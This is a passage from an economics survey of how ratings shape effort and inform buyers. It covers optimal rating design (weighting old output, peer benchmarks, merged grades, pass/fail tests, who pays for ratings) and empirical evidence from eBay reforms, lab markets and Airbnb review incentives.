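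These schemes can only influence people who both write and review papers. Everyone in Xiao and colleagues' model does both, but the chairs of ICLR, another machine learning conference, found that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. The main long-term sanction that ICLR (2026) announced was to remove people who had repeatedly written poor reviews from the reviewing pool, which has limited force because it also frees them from reviewing.

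For 2027, ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and it may reject the submissions of those who don't finish in time. It also allows each author only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The chairs acknowledge that this limit gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on papers to which they contributed nothing.

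## Is the rating that motivates most also the one that informs most?

The peer-review scheme of Xiao and colleagues keeps each rating close to the quality its holder delivers. A rater who receives honest reports could instead count recent work more heavily, compare people with their colleagues, or merge several grades into one. In the models below, employers and buyers aren't fooled by this, because they know the rule and pay what they expect to get from someone with that rating. But the rule changes how strongly pay responds to effort, and the rule that makes people work hardest often doesn't give the best estimate of their quality.

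### How much old work should count

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) looks for the rating that draws the most effort from a worker with career concerns, who works to convince employers of their ability. The model is a continuous-time version of Holmstrom's, in which ability drifts randomly around an average. It adds a rater, who sees the output and publishes a rating by a rule fixed in advance. Employers see the rating instead of the output.

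Hörner and Lambert prove that the best rating is a linear function of past output. The rater therefore only has to choose a weight w(s) for output of each age s. One more unit of output today adds w(s) to the rating s years from now, and the worker's reward for it is

**(pay per point of rating) × (the discounted sum of all the weights w(s)).**

The rater cannot put all the weight on what the worker cares about most, because employers pay more for a higher rating only to the extent that it indicates ability. A rating that tracked effort alone would have no effect on pay.

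The best compromise is the sum of two running totals that fade at different speeds. An earlier version of the paper (Hörner and Lambert, 2016) describes one as reflecting the rater's belief and the other as reflecting the worker's preferences. The rater publishes only the sum but must track both totals to update it, whereas the update rules in earlier sections needed only the old rating and the newest report.

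The weights have a fairly simple form if output is the only evidence and employers see only the current rating. Measure time in years, and let a worker's advantage in ability fade at a rate of 1, so that about 63% of it is gone after a year. Let r be the worker's discount rate, and let κ be the speed at which the best estimate of ability discards old output. The best estimate gives output of age s the weight (κ − 1)e^(−κs). The effort-maximizing rating gives it the weight

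**w(s) = Ae^(−κs) + Be^(−rs),**

where A = ½(κ − 1)[1 + (κ − 1)√r/(κ − r)] and B = ½(κ − 1)(1 − r)√r/(κ − r). The first term fades at the speed of the rater's belief and the second at the worker's discount rate.

The table uses κ = 5, which fits a job where ability and luck contribute about equally to the variation in a month's output. Workers leave at random and have no other reason to discount the future. The patient worker stays four years on average (r = 0.25), and the impatient one stays three months (r = 4).

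| Age of output | Weight in the best estimate | Weight that motivates the patient worker most | Weight that motivates the impatient worker most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 month | 2.64 | 2.03 | 3.27 |
| 3 months | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 6 months | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.14 | −0.10 |

For the patient worker, the rating that motivates most gives year-old output about five times the weight it has in the best estimate of current ability. Output that old is almost useless for estimating current ability, but the worker expects to still be there to receive the reward for it.

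For the impatient worker, output older than about five months lowers the rating, so work done today raises ratings for the next five months and lowers them after that. The later drop matters little to the worker, who has an 80% chance of having left by then. Subtracting old output is useful because ability affects old and new output alike, so the difference between them depends less on ability and more on recent effort. The rater can therefore give new output more weight than the best estimate would.

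If effort a costs a²/2, the efficient level of effort is 1. The best estimate induces an effort of 0.76 from the patient worker and 0.44 from the impatient one. The effort-maximizing ratings raise these by 12.5%, to 0.86 and 0.50, but explain only 60% of the variation in ability instead of 67%.

The two ratings coincide when r = 1, because B is then zero and the weights are those of the best estimate. At that discount rate, the worker discounts future pay exactly as fast as old output loses its relevance to current ability.

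A rater who doesn't know how patient workers are takes a risk by departing from the best estimate. If the rater uses the patient worker's weights for the impatient worker, or vice versa, effort falls about 21% below what the best estimate would induce, a larger loss than the 12.5% gain from guessing correctly. Employers who keep old ratings also weaken the scheme, since earlier ratings contain information about ability that the current one leaves out.

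The best estimate is easy to define in this model because employers can subtract the effort they expect. The most informative rating can also look odd when behavior depends on the trait that others want to learn. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, Bonatti and Cisternas study shoppers who buy less so that firms will think they are less keen and charge them lower prices. Firms then learn most from a score that gives old purchases more weight than Bayes' rule would if firms could see each purchase.

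### Comparing people with their colleagues

In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) asks a similar question about several workers who each produce one output. Publishing the output is best when there is only one worker, but with several, the rater also has to decide how much each worker's rating should depend on the others' results.

Colleagues often come from the same pool of recruits, so a colleague's success is a sign that the worker is able too. But it also makes the worker's own success look more like talent and less like effort. If employers see everyone's output, a worker gets some credit for colleagues' success and has less reason to work for their own.

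When ability and noise follow normal distributions and each employer sees only its own worker's rating, the effort-maximizing rating is

**½ × (best estimate of ability) + ½ × (effort score).**

The effort score measures how far a worker's output exceeds what the colleagues' output would predict, and the rater scales it to vary as much as the best estimate does. The same rule gives Hörner and Lambert's weights when the worker's own output at other times replaces the colleagues' output.

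In this example, two workers' abilities each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Effort a again costs a²/2. The table compares a job where the noise in output has a variance of 0.25 with one where it has a variance of 4.

| What the employer sees | Effort, precise output | Ability explained, precise output | Effort, noisy output | Ability explained, noisy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
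| Both outputs | 0.74 | 81% | 0.19 | 25% |
| The worker's own output | 0.80 | 80% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Effort-maximizing rating | 0.83 | 74% | 0.21 | 23% |

Showing employers both the worker's and the colleague's output is the most informative policy in both jobs, but it motivates least. When output is precise, the rating that motivates most marks a worker down by 0.16 for each unit the colleague produces. When output is noisy, it marks the worker up by 0.04 per unit, because the worker's own output is such a weak signal of ability that employers would otherwise barely respond to the rating. Yildirim shows that the sign changes where ability and noise have equal variances, and that with independent noise the most motivating rating at that point ignores colleagues.

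These gains depend on confidentiality. If every employer can see all the ratings, they can combine them to learn more about each worker, so the rater can hide less. Yildirim proves that publishing everything is then best if workers find effort about equally hard. In the example, effort would fall to 0.74 or 0.19. Workers still prefer public ratings because they do less work for the same expected pay.

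When effort costs differ greatly, even a public rating can motivate more total effort by withholding some information. In Yildirim's example with three workers, one worker's effort costs a ninth as much as each of the others', and abilities again have a correlation of 0.6. Full publication would produce a total effort of 4.62. The best public rating raises this to 4.79. It reduces the effort of the two high-cost workers from 0.42 to 0.15 each but increases the low-cost worker's from 3.78 to 4.49. Confidential ratings would raise the total further, to 5.5.

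### When to merge grades

A rating can also leave out detail by giving different results the same grade. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) analyzes this for a seller whose ability is known. A platform sees a noisy result of the seller's effort and decides what grade to show buyers, who pay the expected value of a product with that grade.

Buyers pay what they infer a grade is worth, which limits what the platform can do. If it merges two results into one grade, buyers pay the average value of the two. Merging therefore moves pay from better results to worse ones, but the platform cannot make the gap in pay between the best and worst results larger than their true difference in value. Whether merging weakens incentives depends on how effort affects the results.

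Consider a project that can end in a failure worth 0, an ordinary success worth 1 or a breakthrough worth 3. With effort, the chances are 30%, 40% and 30%. Three jobs differ in what happens without effort:

- In routine work, effort improves results across the board. Without it the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%.
- In research, effort means taking risks. Without it the chances are 20%, 70% and 10%.
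- In maintenance, effort makes results steadier. Without it the chances are 55%, 10% and 35%.

Buyers expect effort, so they pay 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for the merged grade if the platform combines failures with ordinary successes, and 1.86 if it combines ordinary successes with breakthroughs. The table shows how much the seller's expected pay rises with effort.

| Grades | Routine work | Research | Maintenance |
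|---|---|---|---|
| Every result shown | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Failures and ordinary successes merged | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary successes and breakthroughs merged | 0.37 | −0.19 | 0.46 |

In research, failure is more common among those who try, yet full disclosure punishes it. Merging failures with other outcomes that aren't breakthroughs removes this punishment and keeps the reward for breakthroughs. In maintenance, breakthroughs are slightly more common among those who don't try, so the rating that motivates most doesn't reward breakthroughs and reveals only failures.

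Saeedi and Shourideh prove general versions of these results. Full disclosure induces the most effort if better results are always stronger evidence of effort, a standard assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The best rating merges all results below some threshold if effort makes both very good and very bad results more likely, and all results above some threshold if effort makes both less likely. The proofs cover only ratings under which a better result never lowers expected pay. Merging can also help in routine work if sellers can put effort into improving the measured result without improving the product.

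The rating that motivates the most effort can reduce the total gain from trade. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, results follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal the seller's effort, a, and that effort costs a²/2. Effort is 1 under full disclosure. The platform gets the most effort, about 1.22, by giving the lowest 56% of results the same rating. But the total gain from trade falls from 0.50 to about 0.475, because the extra effort costs more than it adds for the buyer. Such a rating makes sense only if effort also benefits people other than the buyer and seller, as when a company rated on its environmental record cuts pollution.

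Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that the theory may explain some differences between platforms. The delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, which resembles merging at the bottom, while Airbnb's ratings are crowded at the top. This is only a conjecture. Delivery shoppers' effort does not seem much like risky research, and Airbnb's ratings could also be high because guests are reluctant to criticize their hosts.

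### Why a pass/fail test can beat exact scores

Merging can increase effort for another reason if people know their own ability and can choose exactly what quality to deliver. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Peiran Xiao, 2026) studies a school or certifier that wants to maximize average quality. A person with ability θ incurs a cost c(q)/θ to deliver quality q, and the market pays the expected quality given the test result.

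Suppose the cost of delivering quality q is c(q) = q²/2. If the test reveals exact quality, each person delivers a quality equal to their ability. If it only reports whether quality reaches a pass mark, nobody delivers more than the mark, and those who won't reach it deliver nothing. People pass if the reward covers the cost, which requires an ability of at least half the pass mark. Compared with the exact test, the pass-fail test therefore gets more from those who pass but loses what the others would have delivered.

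Xiao's results show which effect is larger. If higher levels of ability are more common than lower ones, a pass/fail test is optimal. For example, suppose ability ranges from almost 0 to 1 and the number of people at each level is proportional to ability. With exact scores, average quality is 0.67. The best pass mark is about 1.15, which is higher than the quality even the ablest would deliver if the test revealed exact quality. With that pass mark, a third of people fail, but average quality rises to 0.77.

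If higher abilities are rarer, excluding the less able does more harm than good. The best deterministic test then sets a minimum quality that everyone can reach and reveals exact quality above it. If the lowest ability is 0.2, the minimum is 0.4. People with abilities between 0.2 and 0.4 deliver a quality of 0.4, and everyone else delivers a quality equal to their ability.

With both tests, buyers know exactly what they are getting. Everyone who passes the first test delivers quality of 1.15, and everyone who fails delivers nothing. But a pass shows only that a person's ability is between 0.58 and 1, whereas exact scores would have revealed it precisely. The pass/fail test is therefore better for someone buying the finished work and worse for an employer who wants the most able person for a different job.

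Random ratings sometimes do better. A certifier could give a seal to every product that meets a minimum standard and publish detailed assessments of some of them, chosen at random. Makers of modest products would work to earn a seal that better products also carry, and makers of excellent products would work because the certifier might publish their assessments. The chance of publication should be higher for modest and excellent products than for those in between, so the scheme weakens the incentives of makers with middling ability.

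Xiao finds that randomizing ratings is worthwhile if people of middling ability are scarce compared with both the more and the less able. More precisely, every optimal rating is random if the number of people falls as ability rises, but the percentage drop for each 1% of extra ability shrinks at some point. For many common distributions, including the normal, lognormal and Pareto, this percentage drop never shrinks and randomization adds nothing, which may help explain why so many real tests are simple.

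### Who pays for the rating

All these raters want effort or quality, but a company that sells ratings wants revenue, and different customers will pay for different information. *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) models a part-owner of a firm who can work to raise its value but may have to sell their shares early. The firm's value also depends on a hidden trait, its type. A rating agency has one signal about the owner's effort and another about the firm's type, and combines them into one rating.

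Investors buy a rating to trade on it. In equilibrium they already predict the firm's effort correctly, so they have no use for a signal of effort, and an agency that sells to them reports only on the firm's type. This rating is as informative as possible about the firm, but it induces the least effort because extra effort would not change the rating or the share price.

An owner who pays for the rating wants a high share price. A rating that responds to effort raises the price by making a promise of effort believable. But investors would ignore the rating if it contained no information about the firm's type, so the agency combines information about effort and type.

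Suppose that the firm's type and the noise in each signal all have a variance of 1. A rating based only on the signal of type explains 50% of the variation in type, but the share price doesn't respond to effort. The mix that maximizes effort puts 59% of the weight on the effort signal. One more unit of effort then raises the share price by 0.35, but the rating explains only 25% of the variation in type. If the variance of type is 4 instead, the market responds more strongly to news about type. The weight on the effort signal that maximizes effort rises to 69%, and one more unit of effort raises the price by 0.89.

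Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the agency sells to investors when shares are easy to trade, which makes private information more valuable, or when the owner rarely has to sell early and so needs a rating less. The agency's most profitable choice may not create the most value. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because once investors can buy the purely informative rating, the market ignores the mixed one.

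Credit ratings are often criticized because firms that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, which gives agencies a reason to inflate them. Charging investors instead would reduce that temptation, but in this model it would also remove the incentive the rating gives the owner. Investors already pay for most ratings of firms' environmental and social records. Chaigneau and Sahuguet note that such a rating may show investors how exposed a firm is to climate risk without giving its managers any reason to reduce the harm the firm does.

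### When the two aims agree

In the models with normal distributions, the conflict between effort and accuracy depends on the correlation ρ between the best estimate of ability and the effort score. Compared with the best estimate, the most motivating rating multiplies effort by (1 + 1/ρ)/2 and the share of ability it explains by (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.8, as in both of the examples based on Hörner and Lambert's model, effort rises by 12.5% and 10% of the information is lost. With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 50% and the loss 25%. The loss is never more than half the information, and it reaches half in the example of the owner-paid rating, where the two signals are uncorrelated.

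If ρ is 1, the rating that informs most also motivates most. This is true for a single worker with a single output, and for a long career in which the worker discounts the future at the same rate that ability fades. The same rating is also best for both purposes when everyone can see all the ratings and workers find effort similarly hard, or when ability is known and better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

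The rating that motivates most is not the most accurate one when effort makes results riskier or steadier, when a worker's patience doesn't match the pace at which ability changes, or when confidential ratings can use colleagues' results as a benchmark. The same is true when people know their own ability and a demanding pass mark would get more from the able than it loses from everyone else. In that last case, only information about ability is lost, because the test still describes delivered quality exactly.

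## Do ratings change effort in real markets, or only sort good sellers from bad?

Sellers with better ratings usually get higher prices, but this would happen even if ratings never made anyone work harder. If every eBay seller took the same care whatever their score, those with better goods would still collect better reports, so buyers would expect more from them and bid higher. *Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi, 2019) explains eBay prices in roughly this way. It finds that reputation is a major cause of price differences, and its model attributes the value of reputation to differences in quality that buyers cannot see. Dellarocas's model of sellers with known ability also produces a premium, because buyers expect sellers with good ratings to put in effort, so we cannot tell from the premium alone which model is right.

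### What buyers pay for a record

Even the size of the premium is hard to measure, because sellers with good ratings also tend to have better photographs, clearer descriptions and quicker answers to questions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, reviewed 15 earlier studies and found inconsistent results. In one study, golf club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more per sale than newcomers, over 10% of the average price. Three others found no benefit from positive ratings.

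They therefore ran an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who prepared matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a newly created identity. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. Because he ran every sale the same way, the extra 8.1% was for his record. But the experiment could not show whether the prospect of earning such a premium makes sellers more careful.

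A smaller trial compared new identities with one or two negative ratings to new identities with none, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. The incentive condition for effort depends on D, the value a seller loses through one more bad report. D can be close to zero for a newcomer even when a long, clean record is worth a lot.

### Telling effort from sorting

Ratings can sort sellers, which changes who sells and how much they sell, or they can change the effort a given seller makes and so what that seller delivers. The most useful evidence comes from tracking the same sellers as their incentives change. For example, a platform might change its rules so that poor service is more likely to lead to a complaint. Incentives also change when a seller is about to leave the market, and a seller who worked hard only to protect a good rating should then stop making the effort.

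Both kinds of evidence are weakened because researchers usually know the quality of a sale only from the buyer's report, and a new rule can change how buyers report as well as how sellers behave.

### Strangers, records and partners in the laboratory

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, avoided this problem by creating markets in which a computer recorded every shipment. They recruited 144 students at Penn State University and put 48 in each of three markets, which ran for 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each. The buyer could spend that money on an item that was worth 50 cents to them and cost the seller 20 cents to supply. Both ended the round with 50 cents if the seller shipped the item, but a seller who kept the money and sent nothing ended with 70 cents and left the buyer with nothing. Everyone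 played both roles.

| Market | What buyers knew about the seller | How often buyers ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Nothing | 37% |
| Strangers with feedback | Complete, accurate shipping record | 56% |
| Fixed partners | The same record, from their own dealings | 83% |

Feedback made completed trades 2.8 times as common as they were among strangers. Among partners, completed trades were 1.8 times as common as they were with feedback. Sellers in the strangers market shipped a little over a third of the orders they received. With feedback, the figures imply they shipped around 70%.

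Sorting could explain part of that increase, because buyers favored sellers with good records. With feedback, they ordered 65% of the time from a seller who had shipped the last order and 33% of the time from one who hadn't. Buyers' average earnings imply that sellers with the better record shipped about 80% of orders and the others about 34%, so the record helped predict whether a seller would ship.

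The last two rounds are better evidence that ratings change effort. Each player sold for the last time in one of those rounds, and a good record was useless after that. Buying and shipping both collapsed in the feedback market, although the same people had been trading with the same records a few rounds earlier. People who shipped because they were honest would have continued, and a few did. Most of the others seem to have shipped earlier to protect their records.

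In the theory of labels, it makes no difference whether a buyer learns about a seller from experience or from a record, so the feedback market should have done as well as the partners market. It did worse. One reason Bolton and colleagues suggest is that buyers who try a seller without a record take a risk that mostly benefits others. In the feedback market, these buyers earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents they could have kept, while later buyers saw whether the seller had shipped. A buyer with a fixed partner uses that information in their own later purchases.

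The other reason is that buyers held bad experiences with one seller against others. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers ordered about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived and 58% if it hadn't. A seller who ships therefore also makes the buyer more willing to trust other sellers, so it receives only part of the benefit. Both problems remained even though every report was true, so better reporting alone would not solve them.

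### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, looked for such changes in the careers of real sellers. They sampled 819 eBay sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies (collectible toys) and gathered the comments each had received since joining. They counted neutral comments as negative and used the number of comments as a stand-in for the number of sales.

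Laptop sellers' sales grew by about 7% a week in the four weeks before their first negative and shrank by about 7% a week in the four weeks after it. Growth rates for the other goods fell by 13 to 18 percentage points. Later negatives had no consistent effect. These results are more consistent with models in which buyers are unsure what kind of seller they face than with Dellarocas's equilibrium, where every negative harms the seller equally. Buyers' uncertainty may also explain the contrast with the postcard experiment, since buyers learn more from a first complaint about a seller with a long, perfect record than from one about a newcomer they already distrust.

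Negative ratings also came faster after the first one. Among 311 sellers with several negative ratings, the first came after 241 sales on average and the second after another 189. For laptop sellers, the figures were 93 and 59.

Buyers might simply have become readier to complain once somebody else had done so. Cabral and Hortaçsu tested this in several ways:

- Sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first negative than against later ones, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the delay before the first.
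- Buyers who left first negatives were not unusually critical of other sellers.
- A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second to be nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce.
- The reasons for complaints hardly changed. The share about items that never arrived, which leave little room for opinion, rose from 10% to 13%.

These tests suggest that the sellers changed, but not necessarily that they put in less effort. In the 2004 version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's paper, a seller whose reputation suffers has less reason to work, and so works less. The 2005 version also considers sellers who get worse for other reasons. For example, losing a reliable supplier may cause both a dealer's first complaint and the more frequent complaints that follow.

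The evidence on departing sellers is ambiguous in the same way. By January 2004, 256 of the 819 sellers had stopped trading or had accounts that eBay no longer recognized. Sellers with fewer positive ratings were more likely to have left. In their last 25 sales, departing sellers received negatives 4.4% of the time on average, compared with 1.6% over their whole careers. One of them, with 22,755 positives, received 11 negatives in the last 25 sales and only 54 in all earlier sales. This resembles the last rounds in the laboratory, where sellers had no future sales to protect. But a seller who falls ill or runs out of money may also serve buyers badly and then quit, without planning to cheat anyone.

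### eBay's 2008 reform

Until May 2008, a seller who received a negative rating on eBay could give the buyer one in return, and fear of this kept some buyers from complaining. eBay then limited sellers to giving buyers a positive rating or none. Buyers became more likely to complain when a seller shirked, so sellers had more reason to work, even though the reform did not change their skills or costs. The reform also exposed sellers who could not do better, some of whom might lose customers or leave the site.

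**The case for effort.** Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed almost 15,000 eBay users sampled a year before the 2008 reform. They measured service with separate anonymous ratings, which eBay had introduced in 2007 and the reform left unchanged. Buyers gave one to five stars for the item's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, so they couldn't identify a critic and retaliate.

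After the reform, the average seller's score rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Most scores were so close together that this was equivalent to moving from the 40th percentile of sellers to the 60th. The calculation compares each seller's score with their own earlier score, so the departure of bad sellers cannot have caused the increase. Sellers who had scored below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the rest by 0.03.

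Klein and colleagues found no sign that the reform drove sellers out. About 1.2% left each month beforehand, and the reform changed that rate by 0.04 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The exit rate of the lower-rated half did not rise either. They concluded that even poor sellers found it easier to improve than to leave. In a sample of 470 earlier complaints, 43% mentioned poor communication and 38% an item that never arrived, problems that most sellers could fix without special skill.

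Two other explanations for the higher scores fit the data less well than better service. Scores had barely been rising before the reform, which counts against simple rating inflation. The number of star ratings per ordinary rating rose slightly, whereas it would probably have fallen if unhappy buyers had moved their complaints from the anonymous stars to the ordinary ratings once that was safe. The ordinary ratings also changed as the effort explanation would predict. Among people who mainly sold, the share of positive ratings dropped by about 0.7 percentage points at the reform, as buyers became free to complain, and then recovered.

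**The case for sorting.** *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) uses eBay's internal records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. After the reform, negative ratings fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. Continuing sellers improved, but sellers with poor records also sold less. Before the reform, each past retaliation against a buyer was associated with about 18 fewer sales over the next six months. After the reform, it was associated with more than 70 fewer. The average seller sold only 30 items in six months, so these estimates mainly reflect the larger sellers.

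The study divides the improvement between effort and sorting by calculating what would have happened if only the sellers' market shares had changed, or only their conduct. In its example, a weak seller has 40% of the market and disappoints 10% of its buyers, while a strong seller has 60% and disappoints 5%, so 7% of all buyers are disappointed. The weak seller's share then falls to 20%, and the strong seller improves until it disappoints only 1% of its buyers, which lowers the overall rate to 2.8%.

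If only the market shares had changed, the total would have fallen to 6%, so sorting would account for 24% of the improvement. If only the strong seller's conduct had changed, the total would have fallen to 4.6%, leaving 43% of the improvement for sorting. The answers differ because the strong seller's improvement lowers the total more when that seller has more customers, and this extra benefit can count toward either cause.

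Hui and colleagues applied both versions to the real data, comparing either one month or three months on each side of the reform. They also repeated the calculation after projecting each seller's earlier trends forward. The table gives the share of the improvement that they attribute to sorting:

| Measure of poor service | Three months | Three months, allowing for trends | One month | One month, allowing for trends |
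|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low star ratings | 75–77% | 65–81% | 56–77% | 90–94% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49–60% | 66–72% | 79–93% | 86–97% |
| Complaints | 60–70% | 66–85% | 42–54% | 61–78% |

The headline range of 49% to 77% comes from the first column of the table. Across the whole table, the share left for effort runs from 3% to 58%, so the method supports a large role for sorting but doesn't establish exactly how large. Sorting generally looks more important over one month than over three, perhaps because buyers can switch sellers at once while sellers need time to improve.

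Klein and colleagues and Hui and colleagues disagree partly about what counts as sorting. Klein and colleagues looked mainly at whether sellers left, while Hui and colleagues counted any loss of market share. The second definition suits eBay better, because a dealer whose business has failed may still sell an old phone once a year and so not count as having left. Hui and colleagues also object that the sellers in Klein's sample had already survived for a year before the reform, and such sellers are less likely to quit than newer ones. But their own estimate of the rise in the exit rate depends heavily on how they define inactivity. It was 16.5% under one definition and 1.6% under another.

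When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein's data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to sorting. But Klein and colleagues had checked whether weaker sellers shrank as well as whether they left, and found no sudden drop in the number of ratings those sellers received. Their figures for 2008 show that the better-rated half of sellers was already gaining volume relative to the other half before the reform, and continued to do so at a similar pace afterwards. A simple comparison of market shares before and after would wrongly attribute this trend to the reform. Such trends probably don't explain the whole disagreement, since allowing for them in Hui's own data did not reduce the role of sorting.

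Both teams find that the same sellers served buyers better after the reform, which is the best evidence from a large market that ratings can change effort. But neither had a comparable market without the reform, and eBay made other changes in 2008 while the economy was in recession. The evidence on buyers' loyalty is inconclusive. Hui and colleagues found that buyers became less likely to stay away for six months after a purchase, but four of the five versions of that estimate had the opposite sign when they left out the months between the announcement and the reform.

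### A harder badge to earn

In September 2009, eBay made its badge for the best sellers harder to earn. The old "Powerseller" badge required a minimum volume of sales, 98% positive ratings and an average of 4.6 stars. To earn the new "Top Rated Seller" badge, sellers also had to keep disputes and one- or two-star ratings to about 0.5% of sales, or to fewer than a handful of cases. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) uses this change to study which sellers improve when a standard becomes stricter.

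A simplified version of their model has equal numbers of sellers with qualities of 1, 2 and 3. The middle sellers can raise their quality to 3 at a cost that varies among them. Buyers see only whether a seller has a badge. If the badge requires a quality of 2, sellers with it get an average price of 2.5 and the rest get 1. The middle sellers already have the badge, so improving brings them no reward. If the badge requires a quality of 3, sellers with it get 3 and the rest get at most 1.5. Middle sellers now gain at least 1.5 by improving, so those who can improve for less than that will do so. The weakest sellers also gain, because buyers can no longer tell them from the middle sellers who lost the badge.

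Hui and colleagues compared 400 subcategories of eBay, in some of which many more sellers lost the badge than in others. The results matched the model fairly closely:

| Sellers | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept the badge | No significant change in quality; relative prices rose |
| Lost it and regained it within three months | Quality improved |
| Lost it and did not regain it | No significant change in quality |
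| Never had it | No significant change in quality; relative prices rose |

Relative prices also fell for sellers who lost the badge. The quality of new sellers spread out at both ends, as the model predicts when a stricter badge rewards the best and worst sellers and discourages those in the middle. Relatively more of the sellers who left came from the middle. The number of newcomers rose most in the subcategories where the badge became much rarer, but this effect faded after six months. The rise in their average quality lasted longer. Many newcomers already had a badge from selling other kinds of goods, which suggests sorting.

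The evidence of effort comes only from sellers who regained the badge. They had to meet the new standard to regain it, so they were bound to look better afterwards even if they had tried no harder. If two equally careful sellers lose the badge and one then has a lucky three months, the lucky one joins the group that improved. The comparison would be more convincing if the sellers who could easily reach the new standard had been identified before anyone knew who had reached it.

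Besides informing buyers, the badge gave Top Rated Sellers a 20% discount on eBay's final sales fee and placed their listings higher in search results. The higher placement made the matching rule depend more on the rating, so D grew for reasons besides buyers' opinions. The study controlled for the share of badged sellers to account for the search change and got similar results, but any extra effort may still have been partly a response to the discount or the higher placement.

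### Inspectors' grades and direct measures of effort

Restaurant hygiene grades offer a test in which trained inspectors do the rating instead of customers. A 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, cited by Klein and colleagues, found that restaurants in Los Angeles County improved their hygiene when they had to display grade cards in their windows. It also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

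Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health finding in 2019. They noted that California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. They also found similar declines in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Without the health finding, the evidence that the cards made kitchens cleaner rests more heavily on inspectors' scores, and an inspector may hesitate to deduct the point that would drop a restaurant from an A to a B.

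A platform can sometimes judge sellers without relying on anyone's opinion. *Designing Quality Certificates*, by Hui, Jin and Liu, examines a 2016 change in which eBay removed most buyer reports from its requirements for the Top Rated badge and added direct measures of what sellers do. Buyers' ratings are closer than these measures to what buyers care about, but they also reflect luck, which can discourage effort. With the error rates from the first section, the expected loss from undeserved punishment is a quarter of the cost of effort. If a record of when the seller posted each parcel reduced the chance of an undeserved bad report from 10% to 1%, the loss would fall to about 2% of the cost of effort.

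Posting speed is a direct measure, but comparing it across sellers once cannot separate effort from ability. A firm with a warehouse can post a parcel the same day more easily than someone selling from home. Researchers would still have to follow the same sellers as the reward for posting quickly changed.

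## Do raters report what they experienced?

A platform can record when a parcel leaves the warehouse, but it learns most of what buyers care about only if they report it. Many unhappy buyers leave no rating, and those who do leave one often rate the sale better than they found it. The theory so far has mostly assumed that buyers report honestly, or that mistaken and missing reports are unrelated to how the sale went.

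### What silence reveals

*Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) reports that more than 90% of the eBay sellers Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied between 2011 and 2014 had ratings that were at least 98% positive. Nosko and Tadelis suspected that many dissatisfied buyers had left no rating, so they divided each seller's positive ratings by total sales instead of by the number of ratings, and called the result "effective percent positive". Two sellers with 60 positive ratings and no negative ones both score 100% on the usual measure, but if one made 80 sales and the other 120, their effective scores are 75% and 50%.

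eBay tested the measure by giving sellers with high effective scores better places in the search results of randomly chosen buyers. Those buyers were more likely than others to come back to eBay. Sellers couldn't see the score, so they had no reason to work harder for it. The experiment shows that silence helps to identify better sellers, which is the sorting role of ratings.

Silence is much less suitable for punishing sellers. Suppose 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, 20% of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one, and the rest say nothing. With the error rates from the first section, a seller who works disappoints 10% of buyers and one who shirks disappoints 50%. The seller who works therefore gets a positive rating in 63% of sales, and the one who shirks in 35%. After 50 sales, a platform that tries to tell the two apart by counting positives has about a 2% chance of error,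 compared with nearly 10% if it counts negatives. But a platform that counted each silence as a complaint would penalize the hard-working seller in 37% of sales, the same drawback this policy had in Dellarocas's model.

Platforms can also try to collect the missing reviews. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that Airbnb guests review their hosts after 69% of stays. In one experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without reviewing a stay. The coupon raised their review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the missing reviews were less favorable than those Airbnb already had.

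*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) studies what happened when Airbnb offered guests coupons to review listings that had no reviews. The listings sold as many nights as before, and the quality of their later stays did not improve. In a blog post with the same title, Fradkin's explanation is that the paid reviews were more negative but tracked quality less closely than the ones guests volunteered. This may be because guests who write only for the coupon have little to say about the room.

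### Retaliation and politeness

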